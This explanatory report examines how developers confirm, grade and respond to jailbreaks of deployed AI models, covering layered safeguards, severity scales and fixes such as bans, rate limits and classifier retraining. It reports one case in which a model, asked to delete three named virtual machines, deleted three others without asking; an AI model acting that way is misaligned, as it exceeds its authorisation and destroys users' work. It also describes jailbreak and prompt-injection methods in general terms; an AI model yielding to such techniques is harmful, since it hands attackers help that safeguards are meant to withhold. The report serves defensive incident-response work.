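# Responding to a confirmed jailbreak in a deployed AI model: rollback to a frozen baseline and the red-team audit before redeployment

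## How a deployed model is protected, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so the model gives help its developer meant to withhold. Developers look for jailbreaks before they release a model, and outsiders keep looking afterwards. After someone confirms a jailbreak in a deployed model, the developer can patch the safeguards and keep the model in service, move users back to an earlier version (a rollback), or end access to the model (a withdrawal). Before a withdrawn model returns, skilled testers can try to break its safeguards again (a red-team audit). The main recent case is Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model on 12 June 2026, after a reported jailbreak and a government order, and restored it on 1 July.

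### The path of a harmful request

Users interact with a production configuration, which is the exact combination of model weights (the numbers that training produces), instructions, classifiers, thresholds, tools and routing behind the chat window or programming interface. Two products can share their weights and differ in almost everything else. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work.

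Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks for a chain of exploits, meaning code that uses several software flaws in sequence to break into a system. Access controls apply first, since they determine what the account may do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the GPT-5.6 models, describes one such arrangement. People who verify their identity and line of work can join an access programme with looser limits on security tasks. Everyone else gets stricter settings, which prohibit chained exploit development.

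The request then goes through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they score as harmful. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier sorts conversations by topic and sends any that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The two larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, have a further check while they write an answer. Classifiers read the model's internal activity, and if the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check confirms that it is harmful or clears it.

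The main model also has a defence of its own, refusal training. The developer trains it on examples of dangerous requests until it declines them by itself. For biology, OpenAI kept this training separate from the training of the classifiers, in order to "decorrelate" the two. Some invented numbers show why that is worth the trouble. If refusal training fails on one harmful request in ten, and the classifiers miss one in five, then one request in fifty gets through both, provided that the failures are independent. If the requests that fool the model are also ones that fool the classifiers, the figure is one in ten. (An attacker who searches on purpose for a prompt that beats both layers is not sampling at random, so the more comforting figure holds only for careless misuse.)

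When a classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, the system can refuse the request or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user it has done so, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic said at launch that under 5% of sessions trigger this fallback.

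The remaining layers work after the model has responded. Forrester also notes that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so reviewers can search it. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts at exploit chaining. An account that crosses a set threshold goes to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove its access to the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban it. These measures can't retract an answer the user already has, but they do limit how long one person can keep trying.

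Anthropic calls this arrangement "defense in depth", and published test results support it. OpenAI tested its two-tier monitor on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, many of them borderline, and it caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Those conversations were harder to classify than ordinary traffic, but a determined attacker's would be too.

### What a developer can change in hours

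Some of these layers are settings, such as thresholds, routing, access rules and account bans, which developers can change without retraining anything. The change itself probably takes hours, plus time for testing. OpenAI, for example, puts its rules on when a model must ask for confirmation before a risky action in the system message, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and lists rapid updating as one of the benefits.

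Training a classifier to recognise something new takes longer. Anthropic announced a retrained cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 on 30 June, eighteen days after the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a broader revision that took "several weeks". Staff rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged dangerous material. The new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The retraining was meant to better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Relaxing a threshold could have produced a similar drop in an afternoon, but it would have let through more of both.

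Refusal training is the slowest layer to change because it is part of the main model's weights, and a new training run can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data where earlier models had refused too little or too much. The share of harmless biology questions that the model did not wrongly refuse rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of safe responses on OpenAI's test of severe biology prompts fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. These figures cover the models without their classifiers. On the day a jailbreak is reported, a developer has mostly broad measures available, and more precise ones take weeks.

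### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Definitions of "jailbreak" vary in breadth. OpenAI's system card uses the word for prompts that get around a model's refusal training, and the company runs its main jailbreak test with the other production safeguards switched off. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites a broader definition from Microsoft, under which a jailbreak is any technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. The broader definition is more useful for a product in public use, because a classifier may still block a prompt that gets past the model's refusal training. Some writers use "bypass" to mean the same thing.

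A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content, to get an answer. Testers often use the term more narrowly, calling a jailbreak universal "in the cyber domain" when it works across many hacking tasks, even if it does nothing for biology. Breadth is a matter of degree, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now scores it from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

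A jailbreak's breadth matters so much because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new workaround for each exchange becomes less likely to succeed with every step. If each workaround had a 90% chance of working, fifty in a row would succeed about once in 200 tries. Retries improve those odds, but each failure also gives account reviewers more evidence. A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty because the same technique works for the whole sequence. OpenAI therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task.

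### What is not a jailbreak

The attack most similar to a jailbreak is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. The user carries out a jailbreak but is typically the victim of a prompt injection, so banning the user's account in response to an injection would punish the wrong person. The terms are not fully settled. In an August 2026 addition to its system card, OpenAI also describes "direct" prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

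Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it is given, is different from a jailbreak, though people sometimes present it as one. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic puts such leaks out of scope. It does not regard them as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its system prompts itself.

A model can also misbehave without an attacker. During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, picked three others without asking, and ran the destructive clean-up on those, possibly destroying unsaved work. A classifier trained to detect hostile prompts would not have helped, because no prompt was hostile. The remedy lies in the model's training, its permissions and the user's supervision.

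### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is hard to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes exploit development, which both professional security testers and attackers do. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other available tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and patching. The classifiers are supposed to block all prohibited and high-risk dual uses and allow benign ones.

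A classifier that drew its line exactly at the edge of the high-risk category would let dangerous requests through whenever it made a small error. Anthropic therefore draws the line further out, so the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This buffer, called the safety margin, overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use and includes some benign requests. It helps against jailbreaks because a prompt that only just gets past the classifier lands in the buffer, where the answers are of little use to an attacker.

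Anthropic illustrates the idea with five cases. Cases A and B show two settings of the margin, and cases C to E show jailbreaks of increasing depth.

| Case | What happens | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ordinary margin | The classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, plus some that are probably benign | Requests that look clearly safe |
| B. Fable 5's wider margin | The classifier blocks many more benign requests and misses fewer harmful ones | A smaller set of clearly safe requests |
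| C. Minor jailbreak | A prompt slips past the classifier but stays inside the margin | Material very unlikely to be harmful |
| D. Narrow harmful jailbreak | A prompt breaches the classifier and reaches past the margin | One specific harmful behaviour |
| E. Universal jailbreak | One technique opens up a whole class of requests | A wide range of harmful behaviours |

Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in case C. This is the developer's own judgement, and the scheme leaves room to dispute it. Anthropic says a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful" behaviour as well as the margin itself, so the boundary between C and D depends on what counts as harmful. The boundary also moves as other models improve, because Anthropic treats the discovery of a software flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models could not have found it. In late June,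 with Fable 5 still offline, CNAS described the severity of the reported jailbreak as contested.

The margin also blocks legitimate requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which frustrated people who wanted a lab result explained, and the August revision was meant to allow some of those questions. But narrowing the margin makes a small breach more likely to reach harmful material. Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier still "generally" fires on dangerous and dual-use biology, which is somewhat reassuring but is not a measurement.

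### Why developers expect some jailbreaks in every model

Refusal training and classifiers both learn from examples where to draw the line between allowed and forbidden requests. No set of examples covers everything a person might type, so the learned line is an estimate in the gaps, and it is wrong in some places. CNAS concludes that all models are vulnerable in principle. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and compares jailbreaks to bugs, which all software has. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

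That more limited aim looks achievable, at least for a time. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two broke for under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which had inside information about OpenAI's safeguards, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing, so a model's resistance depends on the attacker's budget and access.

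A low failure rate also adds up over many attempts. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of being jailbroken in a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be about half. Russian cybercriminals, not just researchers, have already used jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

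A developer that releases a capable model should therefore expect to hear about a working jailbreak. Prevention determines only how often that happens and how serious the first reported jailbreak is. Both companies plan for this. In June, Anthropic was setting up a team to provide round-the-clock monitoring of the channels through which people submit jailbreaks. OpenAI keeps a rapid response team during deployment and expects it to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again.

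## How a jailbreak is confirmed and graded

When a developer receives a jailbreak report, it has to find out whether the safeguards failed and, if so, how much the failure matters. These two questions are easy to confuse, as people did in the first public argument over Fable 5, in June 2026.

### What confirmation requires

Testers can call a jailbreak confirmed once they have reproduced the behaviour on the production configuration, shown that it breaks one of the developer's stated policies, checked that the output is accurate enough to be useful, and measured how often the technique works over repeated tries.

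Testers have to reproduce the jailbreak on the production configuration, since a prompt that works on Mythos 5 shows little about Fable 5. They also need to record which model answered, because some requests fall back to Opus 4.8. And they should try variations of the prompt as well as the original, as CNAS recommends for the US government's own handling of reports. A reported prompt that no longer works may need only a small change to work again. In a related experiment by NIST, the US standards agency, the strongest existing attack worked on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the strongest attack written specially for that model worked 81% of the time, according to *Claude Jailbreak Risk Has Moved Beyond Chat*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent. The experiment tested prompt injections in a simulated setting, not jailbreaks.

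The developer needs a written policy, or the reporter and the developer will disagree about what the model should refuse. The policy also needs a date, because the rules can change. Anthropic moved the boundary of its biology classifier in August 2026, so Fable 5 could have been meant to give an answer in September that broke the rules in July.

Accuracy matters because a model that stops refusing may still give vague or wrong instructions in a confident tone. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a test of 346 prompts for these "empty" jailbreaks. The test records whether the model refused and also scores its answers on a continuous scale. How testers judge accuracy depends on the subject. They can run exploit code against an isolated copy of the target software, but for chemical weapons they mostly depend on experts reading the answer, because they won't synthesise a nerve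 agent to check a recipe.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* includes the success rate in its definition of a universal jailbreak, which must work "reliably". But an unreliable technique can still be dangerous, since an attacker can write a script that retries it. In the NIST experiment, the average success rate on a selected set of tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after repeated attempts, so a rate means little unless testers also give the number of attempts. Failing to reproduce a jailbreak also doesn't rule it out. If a developer tries a prompt twenty times, a technique that works 14% of the time will fail every time in about one such test out of twenty, yet an attacker who keeps retrying it would probably succeed.

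### The June 2026 claim against Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt.

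Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers had kept working. It examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous material.

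Pliny's claim was unconfirmed under the four requirements. Nobody independent had reproduced it. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that neither side's position had outside verification at publication. The fallback to Opus 4.8 might explain the outputs that Anthropic attributed to something other than Fable 5, though SecurityWeek doesn't say which model wrote them. It is also unclear whether all the answers broke a stated policy. Anthropic says its classifiers should allow benign uses such as high-level descriptions of cyber activity and widely known security practices, so a general answer about hacking may have been permitted. Screenshots can't show whether instructions work, and the press accounts give no success rate from either party.

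Anthropic's denial doesn't settle the matter either. The company examined the evidence itself, and its review of usage could find only what its own monitoring and reviewers recognised as dangerous. It also used a strict definition, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition, getting past refusal training doesn't count, although refusal training is one of the safeguards. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic used the word more loosely, for "minor" jailbreaks that reach only material very unlikely to be harmful. According to Daily Security Review, most public disputes of this kind arise because developers reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass, while researchers apply it to any method that produces restricted output, even inconsistently.

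The two accounts are compatible for the outputs that did come from Fable 5. Pliny may well have defeated one layer of the safeguards, and the resulting outputs may have had very little value.

### A harmless answer that slips through

Suppose a user finds a wording that gets Fable 5 to scan code for well-known flaws, a request its classifier normally blocks. The flaws it finds are real, and testers find that the wording works nine times in ten on the production configuration. Any current model could have done the same job.

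Most of the definition is easy to apply here, but the part about stated policy is not. The request is low-risk dual use, which Anthropic allows in many cases and blocks in many others as part of its safety margin. No published rule specifies whether this request is allowed, so the tester's only evidence is that the classifier usually blocks it.

Penligent argues that a bypass still matters when another public model gives similar output, because a control built to block a class of behaviour has failed. That seems right for deciding whether to confirm the jailbreak. The same wording might also work for requests well beyond the safety margin, and a developer that dismissed the report as harmless would have no reason to check. But the developer should not treat every confirmed bypass as serious. A wide margin leads to more reports of harmless breaches than no margin at all, so a fixed penalty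 per report would put the more cautious company at a disadvantage. The developer should therefore record the bypass as confirmed and use the grade to show how little it unlocked.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. The scale grades jailbreaks at five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

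| Axis | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Output that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth of capability gain | One technique that works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | A technique that works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try | A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries |
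| Discoverability | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential |

Capability gain, or uplift, is what the jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. The score depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject matter. If the technique yields twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones, which lowers the score.

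Capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak that helps professionals scores higher than one that helps only novices. Ease of weaponization concerns the skill with language models needed to use the jailbreak, and graders score it on the assumption that the attacker already has the technique. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, explains this axis as whether someone could automate the technique in a tool that works consistently for people who don't understand it. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits but needs an expert prompter each time could therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

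Graders score capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique may be. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the sum gives a provisional level. That level is a floor. Graders can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- a single output is severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable;
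- no fix is available in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental in the model;
- the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's worked examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

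Because the scores are added, a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. A public, effortless jailbreak with a modest gain may therefore get the same total as a secret one that gives experts far more capability. The power to raise a grade partly corrects for this. A grade can also change without any change in the model, because a technique that scores zero for discoverability while its finder keeps it secret gets the full score once it is public. The grade therefore describes a jailbreak's danger at a given moment, and a developer may have to regrade a report days later.

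### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021. To show how much the date can matter, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw.

In two of its three entries, the date is December 2021, and no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is well above zero, so the graders score the remaining axes. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the sum. But Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an output that justifies raising the level, so the final grade may be higher than the sum indicates.

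In the third entry, a present-day model finds the same flaw, which every scanner now detects. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the finding is graded CJS-0. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in all three entries, and only the tools available for comparison have changed.

The example is simple because it specifies what the model finds. A real report shows a few outputs from a technique that might produce many others. If testers reproduce a jailbreak with Log4Shell as their target, a score of zero means that this output is no use to attackers today, but the same technique might still find a flaw that nobody knows about. Before settling on zero, graders would need to try the technique on harder targets, which takes much longer than checking whether a scanner can match the output in the report.

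### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members include Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles the CJS scale. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four components: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two make up a severity score and the other two a likelihood score. The two scores together produce a rating from low to critical.

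The main difference is how much weight capability gain carries. In the Forum's framework, it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, which should prevent a trivial jailbreak from earning a high rating just because it is famous. Anthropic gives its top score to output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert, while the Forum gives its top score to a jailbreak that leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The Forum's top score therefore depends partly on how much of the model's ability the jailbreak recovers.

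The Forum defines scope more concretely than Anthropic does. A rating of three requires the technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. The framework is provisional, and the Forum advises against relying on it before the comment period ends on 21 December.

### Four other axes, from CNAS

On 26 June 2026, CNAS proposed a different set of axes for the US government to use in deciding how strongly to respond to a jailbreak. *Universality* is how widely the jailbreak works, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. *Depth* is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available to severe and otherwise unavailable. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain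 or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic (CJS) | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it covers | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, across all domains |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
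| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | Depth |

CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes, so its scheme can't produce a single grade to compare with a CJS level. The two schemes would still rank some cases differently.

A jailbreak may work in one exchange but fail as soon as the model starts on a longer task. CNAS cites an example from Anthropic's model card for Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to long tasks with many steps. The extended version is clearly more severe on the depth axis. The CJS scale might register some of the difference under ease of weaponization, since the model then does more of the work, but graders could easily disagree about that. Serious cyberattacks take many exchanges, so depth looks like a real omission from the CJS scale.

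The order also changes for a technique that unblocks one minor hacking task along with help on biological weapons and prohibited sexual content. CNAS would rate it near the top for universality, but its breadth would be low on the CJS scale because only the hacking task counts there.

The reverse happens with an old "Do Anything Now" prompt that anyone can copy and that removes all of a weak model's safeguards. It scores high on universality and diffusion, and perhaps on depth too. If the weak model can do nothing that other tools can't, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A government official reading the CNAS assessment would see three alarming entries and one reassuring one, and would have to decide how much weight to give the reassuring one, a decision Anthropic has already made in the CJS scheme.

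### Developers grade themselves

In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see. Developers like to announce that their models withstood expert testing, and admitting to a severe jailbreak would hurt their reputation, so they have an incentive to give low grades. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that in his experience developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly argues that a grading framework will have a credibility problem if it is owned by the companies whose models it grades.

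The CJS scale partly addresses this because it is public, so outsiders can score the same jailbreak and compare results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it for that reason. The floor also prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one.

But the floor applies only to the sum, and someone still has to choose the individual scores. A developer that wanted a low grade could give capability gain a zero, which would end the scoring, without having to lower the final level. That score depends heavily on which outputs the developer tests and which tools it compares them with, and the developer normally chooses both. This discretion is the weakest point in the scheme, and publishing the rubric does not remove it.

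Outside reviewers could check a developer's grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want reporters to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could override the expert only if its leadership signed off, and overrides would appear in published statistics, which would make habitual under-grading visible. In the longer run, they want a third party to do the grading. CNAS would give the job to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. Resilient Cyber favours an industry group such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The post's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Independent graders would need access to the production configuration and enough detail to reproduce the attack, which developers may be reluctant to give.

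### The scale covers only cyber misuse

The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, so it could not grade a jailbreak that yielded a working recipe for a nerve agent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. One reply is that Anthropic had to start somewhere, and cybersecurity is the easiest field to start with because testers can run the output and compare it with scanners, public exploits and other models. The same axes would make sense in biology, but grading capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion.

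Scores that cover every subject already exist, though they measure something else. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* sets out the formula that 0DIN uses for submissions to its bug bounty programme, where it rewards people for reporting jailbreaks:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, M the share of tested models, R the share of tested subjects, and F the average fidelity of the successful outputs. 0DIN caps the count at five vendors and ten models. In its example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, so V is 0.6 and M is 0.7, which together add 2.55 points to a score out of ten. If the jailbreak also worked on half the subjects with an average fidelity of 0.8 (figures invented here for illustration), the total would be 6.45.

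The formula does not measure uplift. If a jailbreak works on only one model from one vendor, but on every subject and with perfect fidelity, then in a test of the full five vendors and ten models V is 0.2, M is 0.1, and the score is 6.65. Such a jailbreak cannot score higher, however dangerous the model is, while one that draws the same public information from every chatbot on the market can score ten. The formula may suit a bounty programme that covers many vendors, but it would mislead a developer deciding whether to withdraw one model. A broader CJS scale would therefore need to keep capability gain as its first axis.

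### A baseline that moves

As all models improve, a jailbreak has to unlock more to score above zero. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* shows how fast this can happen. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on building working exploits for the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos. Anthropic also found that someone with the weights can remove most of the model's refusals.

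If graders use GLM-5.3 as the baseline, a jailbreak that unlocked a Mythos-class model's full ability at this task would raise an attacker's success rate by about 1.5 percentage points. In June, when Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, the same jailbreak would presumably have scored near the maximum for capability gain.

Defenders of the moving baseline can argue that the grade exists to guide a response, and that there is little point in withdrawing a model to deny attackers something they can download. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a jailbreak graded zero can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through ordinary policies and security practices. A tool also shouldn't count as available merely because it exists. Tom's Hardware points out that running GLM-5.3 at a usable speed takes an enormous amount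 of computing power, which most criminals don't have. According to Mitchell, the CJS scale counts a material cut in the expertise, time or resources an attack needs, so a jailbreak of a cheap hosted model could still score above zero.

These replies work for a single incident but are less convincing for the industry as a whole, because each developer's baseline consists largely of other developers' models. When one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, every comparable jailbreak elsewhere gets a lower grade, and if other companies respond by relaxing their own safeguards, grades fall further. Graders could at least publish the date and the list of comparison tools with each grade, so that readers can tell whether a low grade reflects a mild jailbreak or more dangerous alternatives.

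### What the jailbroken model can reach

Resilient Cyber bases a further objection on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a partial model for Anthropic's proposal. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the scores with a decision procedure based on more of the context.

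The CJS axes also leave out where the model is deployed. A technique that works on both a customer-service chatbot and a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems would get the same grade for both. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it grades the technique for the model as a whole and can't know what each customer has connected to it. That leaves customers to adjust the grade for their own systems. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most organisations never did this with CVSS.

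## Fixes that leave the model in service

Withdrawing the model hurts every user, so after grading a jailbreak, a developer will usually look for a narrower response first.

### The 2023 framework

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the options nearly three years before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Their framework borrows from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins, and it sorts the restrictions a developer can place on a deployed model into five kinds:

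- limits on users, such as blocking known abusers, or keeping a list of approved users who retain access when others lose it;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- limits on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or shortening the text that the model can take into account at once;
- limits on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from outside tools;
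- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

The work has four stages. In preparation, the developer models threats, decides what will trigger each restriction, assigns responsibilities and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. In monitoring, it watches how people use the model and passes worrying cases to whoever can act on them. In execution, it applies a restriction and informs customers and the authorities. In recovery, it repairs the model, restores service and reviews what went wrong.

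In a hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, and users start building agents (programs in which the model works through a task by itself) that the old cap had made impractical. Journalists discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls.

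Events in 2026 supported the emphasis on preparation. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in the framework's terms is a limit on users. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and would have had to build one in advance, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Practice has since changed in other ways. Output filtering was one item in a long list in 2023, but classifiers now provide much of the protection for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The framework also focused on tightening restrictions after something went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI now launch with strict settings and loosen them as they learn more, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

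The framework still covers only models that users reach through a service the developer controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't enforce most of these restrictions.

### Six fixes compared

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except for the classifier, and they assume that the developer already has the necessary tools.

| Fix | Speed | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
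|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Minutes | One known abuser | Some innocent users lose access | The abuser opens a new account, or others know the technique |
| Rate limit | Minutes | Long or automated attacks | Heavy users have to wait | The attack is short, or uses many accounts |
| Disabling a tool | Hours | Attacks in which the model acts by itself | Everyone loses the tool | The attacker needs only text |
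| Identity check | Hours | Anonymous misuse | People who can't verify themselves lose features | Someone steals or abuses an approved account |
| Changed instruction | Hours | Prompts like those it was written for | The model may become too cautious elsewhere | The jailbreak makes the model ignore instructions |
| Retrained classifier | A day to several weeks | The technique and its close variants | More harmless requests may be blocked | Attackers find a different technique |

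Banning a user doesn't stop the jailbreak from working for others, so a ban helps most while few people know the technique. When a business builds a product on a model, thousands of its customers may share one account, and a ban would cut off all of them for one person's misuse. OpenAI therefore lets such businesses label their traffic with an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some legitimate defensive work looks like an attack.

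Rate limits work because serious attacks take many exchanges. A cap of 20 exchanges an hour stretches a 200-exchange attack to ten hours, which gives account reviewers more time to notice it. An attacker who splits the work across ten accounts can finish in one hour. A cap also does little to prevent harm when the attacker needs only one useful answer.

Disabling a tool matters most for models that act on their own. A model with no network access can't attack a remote system directly, though it can still write code for an attacker to run. Disabling a tool also disrupts every customer product that depends on it.

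Identity checks let a developer reserve risky capabilities for people it has vetted. Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk dual uses of Fable 5, even for professionals, until it has better means of limiting access to "known good actors". But attackers have reason to steal approved accounts. In a second hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get past a company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, then removes it for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme partly addresses this problem by requiring individual members to turn on stronger account security to keep using the most capable models. Members who don't turn it on are returned to the default limits.

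Changing the system message is quick, but it works only if the model follows the new instruction, and many jailbreaks work by getting the model to ignore its instructions. The change is most useful as a stopgap while the developer trains a classifier.

### How a classifier is patched

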